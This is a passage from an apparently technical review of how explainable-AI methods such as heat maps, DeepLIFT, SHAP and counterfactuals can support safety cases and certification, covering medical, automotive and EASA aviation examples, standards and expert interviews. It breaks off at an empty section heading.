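A developer can, however, repair a fault that the reviewer has found and confirmed. This fits the view of the 15 experts whom Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*. They expected explanation methods to be more useful for developing safe AI than for certifying it.

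## The argument from explanations to safety, premise by premise

To use explanations for certification, a developer has to get from a heat map to a claim about accidents. The shortened safety case for a pedestrian detector, which relied on heat maps of a sample of images, skipped most of the steps. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The explanations are faithful, so the detector really does respond to what the heat maps highlight.
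2. The explained images represent those the detector will meet in use.
3. The reviewer can tell sound reasons, such as the outline of a person, from unsound ones, such as a zebra crossing.
4. Having sound reasons makes the detector less likely to cause a stated hazard, such as a missed pedestrian.
5. The explanations therefore support the claim that the detector is safe enough.

### What evidence each premise needs

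| Premise | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Tests on this network showing that changes to the highlighted parts affect the output as the map implies |
| Coverage | A random sample from the conditions of use, with enough darkness, rain and partly hidden people |
| Review | Trials in which similar reviewers examine a mixture of sound networks and networks with planted faults |
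| Hazard | Measurements showing that the network misses fewer pedestrians when its reasons are sound |

Agreement between explanation methods cannot replace tests of faithfulness. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared scores from several methods with the effects of directly changing a network's internal features. The methods' agreement with each other did not correspond to their agreement with those effects.

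A developer can easily lose coverage by accident. For example, explaining only images in which the network detected a pedestrian leaves out every missed pedestrian, which is the hazard in question.

The link to the hazard gets the least attention, although a network can rely on sound evidence and still produce a dangerous output. In the imagined crash, a van hid the person's legs and the network's score stayed below the detection threshold. A faithful heat map of those images might have highlighted the person's head and shoulders, which are good evidence of a person, but the network would still have missed them. SMIRK was required to miss no more than 7% of nearby pedestrians, and a reviewer cannot determine from heat maps whether it met that limit.

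### The case in favour

Safety assessors have good reason to want explanations. In *Explainability First!*, Borg (2019) asked whether developers should trace a safety requirement implemented by a neural network to the code that calls the machine-learning library, to the weights, or to particular training examples. Borg thought engineers would have to find ways to explain why systems that use neural networks are safe before anyone could certify them.

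The problem has since grown. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that traditional safety cases rely on a fixed design and known ways of failing. Developers of recent AI systems often discover what a model can do only after training it. They may also have no agreed right answers to test against, or depend on another company's model that changes without notice. Lee and colleagues sort the evidence for AI safety cases into seven families, including test results, expert judgement, formal proof and data from use. An explanation therefore doesn't have to support the whole safety claim alone, and a modest contribution could still be useful.

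Explanations can also reveal differences between models that test scores don't show. McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks to predict when patients were ready to come off a ventilator, with almost the same accuracy (86.5% and 87.1%). But DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method, gave age and gender almost no importance in one network and more in the other. The first network also relied more on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. McDermid and colleagues warn that a model that ignores gender may still be biased, but a regulator can at least ask about the importance scores.

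*Explainable AI: Learning from the Learners* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) compares explanation to inspecting a structure. An engineer who knows why a bridge stands up can better predict whether it will survive next winter's storms than one who knows only that it hasn't fallen down. Similarly, a model that has learned the right mechanism should be more likely to work in new conditions.

This is the best argument for using explanations, but it requires a lot from them. A developer who can explain the network's output for an image can usually also check whether that output is right, so the explanation adds something only if it reveals a pattern that holds for other images. For example, it would have to show that the network looks for a head above a pair of legs, not just that certain pixels mattered in this image.

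### Right method, right context, right format

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer a reusable argument for developers who want to include interpretability in a safety case. They draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which claims branch into narrower claims until they reach evidence. The top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and three claims support it:

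- **Right method:** the method explains what the project needs explained, and is faithful enough to the model.
- **Right context:** explanations reach the right people, at the right time and in the right setting.
- **Right format:** those people can understand the explanations and find them relevant.

Their example is DeepMind's system for diagnosing eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues. A second uses the map to produce a diagnosis and a referral, with confidence levels.

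When Ward and Habli fill in the pattern, the method is the structure of the system, which identifies the tissues before making a diagnosis, as clinicians do. The context is the eye clinic, where clinicians see a map alongside every diagnosis, and the format is that map.

The system produces the map as a step towards the diagnosis, so the map is not a post-hoc explanation and the diagnosis certainly depends on it. Every patient's diagnosis comes with a map, so nobody has to check whether the explained cases are representative. A heat map added after training would have neither advantage.

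Even so, the map explains only the step between the two networks, and Ward and Habli acknowledge that nobody has interpreted the networks themselves. If the map shows swelling where the scan has none, a clinician can reject the diagnosis. If the map is right and the diagnosis is wrong, the clinician can tell that the second network made a mistake but not what went wrong inside it.

The pattern also doesn't show that the system is safe, because it supports only the claim that clinicians can understand it. A wider safety case would have to show that their understanding prevents missed or mistaken diagnoses. Ward and Habli leave a more concrete link between understanding and safety to future work. They say the design increases clinicians' understanding and trust, but they cite no measurement of either.

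### Explanations in the ventilator safety case

Jia and colleagues put post-hoc explanations into a safety case. Their model predicts whether a patient will be ready within the next hour to have the breathing tube removed. The safety requirement was that this prediction be timely.

The data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. McDermid and colleagues used the same database for their two networks, with 1,839 patient admissions for training, 229 for tuning and 231 for the final test. The model takes in 25 features, such as heart rate, oxygen levels, sedation and the ventilator's settings.

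Jia and colleagues compared six types of model by how likely each was to rank a randomly chosen patient who was ready above one who was not. A convolutional neural network scored 0.923. Among the models usually considered interpretable, logistic regression scored highest at 0.827, and a decision tree scored 0.808. The team chose the neural network for its performance and used three explanation methods to make up for its opacity.

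**Influential training patients** helped Jia and colleagues decide what data to use. Some patients had needed the breathing tube put back within 48 hours, perhaps because staff had removed it too soon. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without, and the accuracy differed only slightly. They then picked a test patient on whom the networks disagreed. The network trained without the reintubated patients correctly predicted that this patient should stay on the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off it.

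To find out why, they estimated how each training patient $z$ had affected the error on the test patient:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{T} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

$L$ is the network's error on a patient, $\nabla$ is its gradient with respect to the weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. A positive result means that counting patient $z$ slightly more in training would have increased the error on the test patient. Three of the 15 patients with the most harmful effect on the error had had their tubes reinserted. Jia and colleagues therefore kept the version of the network trained without such patients.

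**DeepLIFT** showed which features mattered overall. It compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity for a reference input, here an imaginary patient with the lowest recorded value of every feature. On average across the data set, the five most important features were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen concentration, the ventilator mode and two measures of airway pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. Clinicians and the medical literature supported this ranking.

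Jia and colleagues used counterfactuals from the method DiCE to assess robustness. For a 78-year-old woman whom the model would have kept on the ventilator, DiCE found three sets of changes that reversed the prediction. The smallest sets changed five features. They took this as a sign that the prediction was robust, since a small disturbance seemed unlikely to flip it.

The explanations entered the safety case at three points:

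| Explanation | Claim it supported | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Influential training patients | Training took account of the safety requirement | Relied on one test patient |
| DeepLIFT scores | The model relies on valid clinical factors | No test of whether the scores were faithful to this network |
| Counterfactuals | The model is robust | Covered one patient |

Jia and colleagues call the explanations valuable because they let clinicians apply their judgement to a model they can't inspect, but say the evidence would not justify using the model on patients. One counterfactual example cannot establish robustness, and a developer would often need clinical trials as well. They add that researchers have no agreed way to measure the quality of explanations, and that explanations do not justify what a model does. They recommend adding conventional software checks, measures of test coverage and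 mathematical proofs of properties such as robustness.

The DeepLIFT result is the strongest of the three because it covers the whole data set and could have turned out badly, as McDermid and colleagues' comparison of two networks shows. But the technical advantages cited in the safety case for choosing DeepLIFT, such as avoiding gradients that fall to zero, don't establish that its scores are right for this network. Averaging can also hide problems. If age raised the output for half the patients and lowered it for the rest, age's average score could be close to zero. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* likewise found that averaging removed information about the direction of a feature's effect.

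The counterfactuals are weaker evidence than they seem, because DiCE searches for a varied set of examples rather than the closest one. A smaller change might also have reversed the prediction.

The network may also have partly learned to recognise staff decisions, a problem that more faithful explanations would not solve. All three counterfactuals included a successful breathing trial and a different ventilator mode. Both are relevant to weaning, but staff also arrange trials and change modes when they already believe that a patient is nearly ready. If so, a clinician would approve of the network's reasons, but the network would add little when the staff are wrong, which is when it could prevent harm.

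### Checking explanations against physical laws

Vinuesa and colleagues propose that certifiers check explanations against conservation laws and other established physics instead of relying on a reviewer's opinion. They also propose examining how explanations change under extreme conditions and treating inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain. They warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding and need testing themselves. Their paper sets out a framework but does not apply it to a real certification.

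Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tried a similar check on a small scale. They trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that scientists use as a simple example of chaos. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate a correct explanation of each forecast. They needed a separate reference explanation for each family of methods, because gradients and SHAP scores measure different things.

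The network's forecasts explained 99.99% of the variation in the test data. Yet its explanations could depart most from the physics where its forecasts were best. Good test results therefore don't prove that a model's predictions rest on sound reasons. The finding also weakens the assumption that unsound reasons lead to errors, at least for inputs like those in the training data. A developer who relies on that assumption has to show that it holds for the specific hazard.

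Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, address coverage more directly. They studied a network that converts recordings of a person's movements into the signal a radar would receive. By the Doppler law, the frequency shift $f$ depends on the person's speed towards the radar, $v$, and the radar's wavelength, $\lambda$:

$$f = \frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

The training data contained neither $f$ nor $v$. Chen and colleagues scaled the speed by factors from about −1.16 to 1.16, the range in which the radar can still measure it, and compared the network's response with the law. They then searched for the components responsible and found that half of the network's components accounted for 91% of its agreement with the law. A reviewer would know exactly which speeds the check covered, which heat maps rarely make clear. However, the comparison with the law tests outputs on altered inputs, and it would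 be useful even without the search for components.

These checks need a law to compare with. Radar has one, but no equation defines a pedestrian or specifies when a patient can breathe unaided.

### What 300 sound-looking explanations show

Even if a reviewer could judge every explanation perfectly, sampling would limit what they could conclude. Suppose the reviewer draws 300 images at random from the conditions of use, and all 300 explanations look sound. If a share $p$ of all explanations were unsound, the chance of finding none would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

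$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 1\%$$

The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of explanations are unsound. For a camera that takes ten images a second, 1% would mean one unsound explanation every ten seconds.

For larger samples, the bound is roughly $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of explanations reviewed. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 explanations, all of them sound. At a minute each, reviewing 300 explanations takes five hours, while reviewing 300,000 takes 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Even at that rate, the camera could still produce an unsound explanation about every three hours.

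The real bound would be higher. If the reviewer recognises only half of the unsound explanations, the bound doubles to 2%. Rare conditions are a bigger problem. If 2% of the images show dark scenes, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if the reviewer finds no fault with those six explanations, 39% of the explanations for dark scenes could still be unsound.

A developer willing to examine 300,000 images would do better to test the detector on them. Someone has to label each image with the right answer, but this doesn't have to take longer than judging a heat map, and a computer can do the rest. If the detector made no mistakes, the same formula would give an upper bound on its error rate, and errors lead to the hazard much more directly than unsound reasons do.

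### Why a warning is more useful than a clean result

Explanations are more useful when they look wrong. Suppose that 10% of models use a dangerous shortcut. A review of explanations flags 60% of these models, but also flags 20% of the models without a shortcut. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No shortcut | 180 | 720 | 900 |
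| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

A clean result lowers the probability of a shortcut from 10% to $40/760$, or about 5%, and a flag raises it to $60/240$, or 25%. Three out of four flags are false alarms, so a flag is also weak evidence.

But the reviewer can use a flag to decide what to test. If heat maps highlight zebra crossings, the reviewer can paint out the stripes and see whether the detector still finds the pedestrian. The result doesn't depend on whether the heat maps were faithful. If tests like this always gave the right answer, they would separate the 60 flagged models that have a shortcut from the 180 that don't, and developers could then repair the 60.

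A clean result suggests no such test because it doesn't indicate which feature might be the problem, so the 40 faulty models among the 760 remain undetected. Reviewers could repeat the exercise with other explanation methods, and if the methods made independent mistakes, each clean result would halve the odds of a fault again. Bringing the probability of a fault below 1 in 100,000 would take 14 clean results. Nobody has 14 independent methods, and several popular ones share weaknesses.

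*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) provides a real example of both outcomes. In lateral spreading, an earthquake makes the ground slide towards a riverbank or similar edge. Kumar trained a model on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. Its four features were groundwater depth, distance to the edge, slope and shaking strength. The model's predictions were correct for 82.5% of the test sites.

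Earlier researchers had noticed from SHAP scores that a similar model sometimes predicted less risk when the shaking was stronger, which makes no physical sense. Kumar checked his own model with a separate method, a program that either proves that a model obeys a rule for every input in a given range or finds an input that breaks it. The program found that stronger shaking lowered the predicted risk at one site, which confirmed that the fault first noticed through SHAP was real and that his model had it too.

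SHAP did not reveal that the model broke another rule, which was never to predict spreading where the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep. The program found a site with groundwater at 5.65 metres where the model put the probability of spreading at 91%. SHAP's scores for the site were +1.67 for distance, +0.61 for shaking, +0.52 for slope and −0.12 for groundwater. An engineer reading them would see three good reasons to expect spreading and no cause for concern. The scores correctly showed that groundwater had little effect on the prediction, but under the rule, groundwater that deep should have ruled out a prediction of spreading.

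Proof also has limits. The rules came from engineers' judgement about Christchurch and would need adjusting elsewhere. Forcing the model to respond to each feature in the right direction also made it less accurate. The version that satisfied the most rules, three of the four, was right only 67.2% of the time, while always predicting "no spreading" would be right at about 58% of the sites.

### Four uses of an explanation

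How much these problems matter depends on what someone wants to do with the explanation.

| Use | What has to be true | What happens if the explanation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | The explanation sometimes suggests a real fault | The developer wastes time on a test |
| Supporting a safety claim | All four premises | A dangerous system may go into use |
| Informing an operator | The explanation is faithful in this case, and the operator can use it in time | The operator may follow bad advice or reject good advice |
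| Investigating an accident | The explanation is faithful to the model as it was at the time | The investigator may recommend the wrong remedy |

**Finding faults** requires the least reliability from an explanation method. A developer can use even an unreliable method to suggest possible faults, provided that someone tests them. Jia and colleagues' search for harmful patient records in the training data is an example, although they could have strengthened it by comparing the two networks on many patients.

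**Supporting a safety claim** requires the most from an explanation, because no later test will catch a mistake. A developer could make this easier by making a narrower claim. Altered images can directly test the claim "the detector does not rely on zebra crossings", whereas "the detector has sound reasons" covers shortcuts that nobody has thought of. The developer should also produce new explanations whenever the model changes, as Jia and colleagues advise.

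**Informing an operator** doesn't require a representative sample, since the operator cares about the case at hand. But the explanation has to work without a follow-up test, and trials with doctors give little reason to expect that it will help them catch wrong advice. Jia and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals could show a clinician what has to change before a patient is ready to breathe alone, though nobody had used their model in practice. However, all three counterfactuals for the 78-year-old woman lowered one of the ventilator's pressure settings from 10 to 5. Turning the setting down would change the model's prediction, but wouldn't necessarily make the patient any readier.

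**Investigating an accident** starts from a known failure, so the investigator has one event to explain and can replay it with changed inputs to check the explanation, much as a developer checks a flag. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations would help a driver during a journey, but think using a powerful opaque model in a car might be justifiable if explanation methods could help investigators after an accident. Such explanations might prevent the next accident, but they come too late to inform the decision to allow the car on the road.

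## What certification bodies and standards accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment, published the second issue of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in March 2024. The paper sets out what explanations EASA expects from developers who use machine learning. Companies can use it to prepare for certification, and EASA can refer to it in individual projects until formal rules exist, but it is not law, or even definitive guidance.

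The levels in the title describe how much authority a system has. A Level 1 system assists a person who makes every decision, for example by suggesting an airport to divert to. A Level 2 system can choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it and can override it. EASA left Level 3, where the system has full authority, for a later issue.

Aviation rates criticality separately, on the same scale as DO-178C, from A (most critical) to E. For now, EASA will accept networks that learn from labelled examples only in components rated C or lower, and networks that learn from unlabelled data only in those rated D. Even an excellent explanation would not get a network approved for a component rated A or B.

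### Explanations for engineers and explanations for crews

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability by who needs them. "Development and post-ops" explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want to understand in detail how the system works. "Operational" explainability is for users such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who want to anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has just done.

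The need for operational explanations depends on the system's authority. A display that only makes other aircraft easier to see needs no more explanation than existing equipment. A system that recommends a diversion needs to give the pilot an explanation, because the pilot has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. A fully autonomous aircraft has no pilot to explain anything to, but engineers, authorities and investigators would still need their own explanations.

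Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-16 of the concept paper cover explanations for crews. The developer should decide which outputs need explaining, in how much detail and when, and should let users ask for more. For instance, if a system can lower the landing gear, it should tell the crew beforehand, because this changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation may be useful only afterwards.

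EXP-12, the most demanding of these objectives, requires explanations that let the user judge whether a decision is appropriate. Doctors in the Michigan study followed a biased model's advice even when they had heat maps, so a developer could not assume that heat maps would meet this objective. But EASA's examples of what to include go beyond feature scores to information such as the system's goal, the trade-offs it made, and the source of its data. A pilot who learns that a diversion is based on an old weather report has good reason to question the diversion, and the developer can provide that information without analysing the network.

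EASA suggests in this guidance that people who trust a system may accept less detail, while those who distrust it may want more. Adjusting the detail to match could leave a pilot who trusts the system too much with the least information for noticing a mistake.

### Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09

The objectives for engineers, authorities and investigators are as follows.

| Objective | What the developer should do |
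|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles and expertise |
| EXP-02 | Work out what each of them needs explained |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document explanation methods that meet those needs |
| EXP-04 | Have the system indicate how confident it is in its output |
| EXP-05 | Have it monitor whether its inputs stay within the specified operating conditions |
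| EXP-06 | Have it monitor whether its outputs stay within the specified performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Have it monitor whether its confidence stays within the specified limits |
| EXP-08 | Include the results of this monitoring in the recorded data |
| EXP-09 | Provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain its behaviour afterwards |

Most XAI research concerns only EXP-03. EASA mentions methods for explaining a network as a whole, such as finding the inputs that most strongly activate parts of it. For single outputs, it mentions saliency maps and local approximations, which include LIME. These examples come from a 2021 report EASA produced with Daedalean, a company developing camera-based systems for pilots. EASA calls the examples illustrative and expects better methods to emerge.

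Under EXP-02, the explanations should at least strengthen the link between input and output, help detect remaining bias, and support the "absence of unintended behaviours". The last is the hardest for a post-hoc explanation to support, because finding nothing suspicious in a set of heat maps is weak evidence. The nine objectives also do not include a test of whether an explanation is faithful, although EASA's definition of explainability requires "reliable" information.

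**Confidence and monitoring** count as explainability in the concept paper, although many XAI researchers would call them something else. Suppose a network finds the runway in camera images to help pilots land. Under EXP-04, it might output a confidence of 95% for an image. This figure is useful only if the network has found the runway in about 95% of the images with that confidence. Under EXP-07, the system would also monitor whether confidence had dropped below a set limit, such as 90%.

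EXP-05 deals with the operational design domain, the set of conditions the developer has specified for the network. The system should check both the range and the distribution of its inputs. For example, the specification may allow for snow and for night landings, while the training images include very few snowy nights. A snowy night would pass a check of each condition separately, but a check of the distribution could identify it as unusual.

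These monitors warn the crew when to be careful, but they can miss a shortcut the network has learned. If the runway network relies on the white numbers painted on the runway, it may respond with high confidence to similar numbers on a taxiway in perfect weather, and both the inputs and the confidence would be within their limits. This is a reason to keep EXP-03 as well, because an explanation might reveal the network's reliance on the numbers before anyone flies with it.

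**Recording** under EXP-09 is meant to let the airline monitor whether it is using the system safely, the developer check whether performance is changing, and investigators reconstruct an accident. EASA says recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and continue for as long as the system operates. The record should contain the sequence of inputs and outputs and enough information to identify unexpected behaviour. On an aircraft, the data for accident investigations should be stored in a memory unit that can survive a crash and keep its contents for a long time without power.

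The investigator of the imagined car crash would need similar records. EXP-09 doesn't require the system to store a heat map at the time. This is sensible, because an investigator with the original inputs can use whatever explanation methods are available later, if the developer has kept the network.

### Why EASA puts learning assurance first

EASA says that "learning assurance" is a prerequisite for confidence in a network's performance and behaviour, and that without this confidence, "AI explainability is impractical". Explainable AI is often presented in the opposite order, as a way to gain confidence in an opaque model, and Borg's 2019 paper was titled *Explainability First!*.

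Learning assurance is the planned work of showing that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the network meets its requirements, performs well on new data, and is robust. It follows a W-shaped process made of two Vs. Engineers use a V to show requirements leading down to a design and tests leading back up. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the first V as designing and validating the model, and the second as implementing and verifying it on the hardware that will run it.

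EASA gives little argument for its order, but there is a good case for it. A saliency map that highlights the edges of a runway is encouraging if the developer has already shown that the training and test images cover conditions such as wet runways and low sun, and that the network performs well on them. Without that work, the map describes how an untested network responded to one image, and an authority has no reason to expect the same response on the next approach.

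However, explanations can also reveal mistakes in the evidence that learning assurance relies on. The model that relied on a photographer's tag to recognise horses scored well because the test images had the tag too, and it took heat maps to expose this. A developer who waited until the end of learning assurance to look at explanations could overlook a similar fault.

EASA's position allows for this, because it expects explanation methods to support learning assurance. Developers therefore have to work on both together, and the order matters mainly when they present the evidence. Explanations can help improve the data and tests but can't replace them.

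EASA also accepts that learning assurance may not make a complex neural network transparent enough, so its framework includes a separate step to reduce any remaining risk in such cases. A developer might do this by adding a conventional system that checks the network's output. The developer can then limit the damage from a mistake without knowing why the network made it.

### From the concept paper to binding rules

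On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a step towards formal rules. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the part of the EU's AI Act that contains the duties on transparency and human oversight. The Act requires EASA to build these duties into aviation's own rules, rather than applying them to aviation directly.

The main change is in scope and legal status. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the proposal introduces a common framework for every aviation sector and that a second proposal will link it to existing regulations. The framework classifies systems by their authority and potential effect on safety, and covers explainability, among other subjects. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026. *EASA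 Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) described the agency as moving towards requirements for individual sectors.

EASA published a draft of the concept paper's third issue on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to the EASA (2026) announcement, the draft adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge as MYCIN did. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, says the draft still separates development explainability from operational explainability.

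mefby describes two other ideas in the draft that affect how much a developer needs explanations. The first concerns the missing trace from requirements to a network's weights. The draft treats the operational domain as a substitute: the developer can't say which requirement led to an output, but can say that the output occurred within the conditions the system should be able to handle. This is evidence about where the network works, and it requires no account of how.

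The second is "net safety benefit". If a developer can show that a system makes flying safer overall, they may be able to certify it at the next less demanding level, except where a failure could be catastrophic. The 2024 issue ruled out such reductions for machine-learning components. A developer who could show that a collision warning prevents more accidents than it causes might therefore have less to prove about how it works.

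The industry standard that should fill in the details is not finished. EUROCAE and SAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, are developing it jointly as ED-324/ARP6983. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, are targeted for June 2027. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* predicts that regulators will recognise the standard as a means of compliance, meaning that following it would count as meeting EASA's rules.

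Until then, developers have a clearer idea of EASA's objectives than of how to meet them. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that regulators have given no guidance on which tools and methods meet objectives such as those for the operational design domain. Similarly, a developer can document the use of saliency maps for EXP-03 but does not know whether an authority will consider them sufficient.

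In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests questions for authorities to ask developers, which give some idea of what reviewers might concentrate on. The questions about assurance cover the data, the validation evidence, unusual conditions, and whether the network works on new inputs. Explanations come up only in the questions about the human role, alongside alerts, training and the ability to override the system. Authorities need to understand a system's function, limits and assumptions, but a developer can explain most of these without a post-hoc method.

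### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything is working as designed, such as a pedestrian detector missing someone because of glare. Fresz and colleagues report that ISO 21448 recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software to show that its decisions depend on relevant data and not on artefacts. Developers can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion when they validate or test a model.

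This is close to asking for evidence that a model doesn't use shortcuts, and it gives explanations a more direct role in safety than EASA's suggested questions do. But a pass/fail criterion needs a threshold, and a good one is hard to choose. Suppose a developer requires at least 80% of a heat map's total score to fall inside the pedestrian's outline. A method that mostly traces object outlines, as guided backpropagation can, could meet this criterion even if the network had learned nothing useful. The developer would first have to show that the heat maps change when the network relies on different features.

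The newer ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi and colleagues (2026) searched ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and the AMLAS guidance for requirements that explanations might help meet. They found that ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property. The document also contains a model of cause and effect for safety analysis, and lists counterfactual analysis and causal Bayesian networks (diagrams of causes with probabilities attached) among the possible techniques.

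A standard may list a technique without requiring it. Priyadershi and colleagues sorted the standards' demands into "hard", "soft" and "gap", but acknowledge that this took judgement because the standards describe results, not methods. They also had to interpret what a standard means by "causal" evidence. A safety analysis might need to trace a chain from dirt on the lens to a blurred image, a low score and a missed pedestrian. A heat map of the blurred image would cover at most one link in that chain.

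A developer can follow AMLAS without using explanations at all, as SMIRK's team did.

The technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) gives general guidance on explanation methods, covering both post-hoc methods and interpretable models. It is meant partly for auditors who judge whether an explanation is sufficient, but it is not specific to safety-critical products.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles on transparency for machine-learning medical devices in June 2024. Under these principles, developers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A company selling an opaque cancer classifier could follow the principles by telling radiologists how well the classifier works for different groups of patients, without providing heat maps.

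US law gives some developers another reason to offer explanations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so it would not help the maker of the cancer classifier. Where it applies, an explanation helps the developer avoid a safety review rather than pass one. The exemption relies on doctors being able to spot bad advice once they can see the reasons for it, and experiments provide little evidence that they can.

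The documents differ both in how strongly they call for explanations and in what the explanations should show.

| Document | Are explanations required? | What they should show |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, 2024 | Expected, but not legally binding | Links between input and output, bias, unintended behaviour; for crews, whether a decision is appropriate |
| ISO 21448 | Recommended | Decisions depend on relevant data |
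| ISO/PAS 8800 | Explainability is a safety-related property; specific techniques are options | Causes and effects in the safety analysis |
| AMLAS | Allowed; SMIRK did without them | Depends on the developer's argument |
| Joint medical-device principles, 2024 | Encouraged where the logic is available | How the device reaches its results |

### What 15 experts expected

Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts who knew both certification and explainable AI (XAI) about combining the two. They excluded two other people who did not know enough about one of the subjects. The researchers found the experts through their own professional networks, and all 15 came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. They rated six of the experts as having the highest level of expertise in certification and five in AI or XAI, but only one in both.

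All the experts considered transparency important, but most said explanation methods were not part of normal development. Customers often did not think these methods were worth paying for. Those who used such methods commonly chose SHAP because it was free and easy to use, although they knew about its weaknesses.

The experts fell into two broad camps on certification, one of which thought explanations would make little difference. They reasoned that certifiers can already set minimum levels of performance, and that explanations of complex systems are either incomplete or too complicated to be useful. Almost all the experts agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without studying users.

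The other camp included many who had used explanation methods successfully. They argued that certification exists to prevent dangerous defects, and that explanations help find defects early. They concluded that explanations should count as a small piece of evidence, alongside testing, mathematical proof and the judgement of human inspectors.

A developer could address both positions by submitting a record of the faults that explanations had revealed, the tests that confirmed them, and the repairs. The record would be evidence that the developer had looked carefully for faults, which the second camp values. A certifier would not have to accept that the final explanations were complete or measure how explainable the model was, the two requirements that worry the first camp.

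### Checking whether evidence is true

Two of the experts raised the problem that certifiers have no process for checking whether a manufacturer's evidence is correct. Certifiers check whether the evidence conforms to the relevant standard and assume that it accurately describes the product.

An honest and careful manufacturer can submit a false post-hoc explanation without knowing it, whereas false evidence about a conventional product usually involves dishonesty or a mistake in the work. If a standard required heat maps for 300 images, 300 clear, well-documented heat maps would conform to it even if the method that produced them was unfaithful to the network.

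Fresz and colleagues see two ways to deal with this. Manufacturers could guarantee that their explanations are correct, which is hardly possible with current methods, or certifiers could examine how the manufacturer produced them, which would require considerable expertise in explainable AI. A standard could make the second option easier by requiring manufacturers to submit the results of faithfulness tests with their heat maps. But those tests also have weaknesses, and one expert complained that the field now has metrics for explanations and more metrics for evaluating those metrics.

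Another expert pointed to two assumptions behind conventional software testing that learned models break.

The *uniformity hypothesis* is that testing one input also gives evidence about similar inputs. If a program brakes whenever an obstacle is less than 14 metres away, a test at 10 metres is a good guide to what happens at 9 or 11, because the same line of code handles all three. With a neural network, it is hard to know which inputs belong together. Even two images that look identical to a tester may need separate tests, because they can differ by invisible noise.

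The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that a skilled programmer will not write safety software that fails in completely unpredictable ways. Nobody wrote a neural network's decision process line by line, so its errors may look random even if everyone involved was competent.

The failure of the first assumption affects explanations as well as tests. A reviewer who sees a sound explanation for one image will want to assume that similar images have similar explanations, but this requires knowing what counts as similar for the network. The expert who described the two assumptions recommended writing down the assumptions behind an AI system and its explanations, a step that developers of conventional software often skip.

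One expert thought that certification might have to change more fundamentally, from requiring systems to meet fixed thresholds to assessing whether using them would reduce deaths and injuries overall. EASA's idea of a net safety benefit is a limited move in this direction. Two experts doubted that technical standards bodies should decide how much explanation society demands, and one of them thought committee members might not have time to keep up with the research.

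The interviews are a useful record of informed opinion, but the sample is narrow. The researchers argue that interviewing similar experts would add little because the main opinions had converged, but people from the same professional networks in three neighbouring countries may agree more than certifiers elsewhere would. The interviews also took place before EASA proposed its rules and ISO published ISO/PAS 8800. They record what experts expected of certification, which may differ from what certifiers decide about a real product.

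### Approvals in practice

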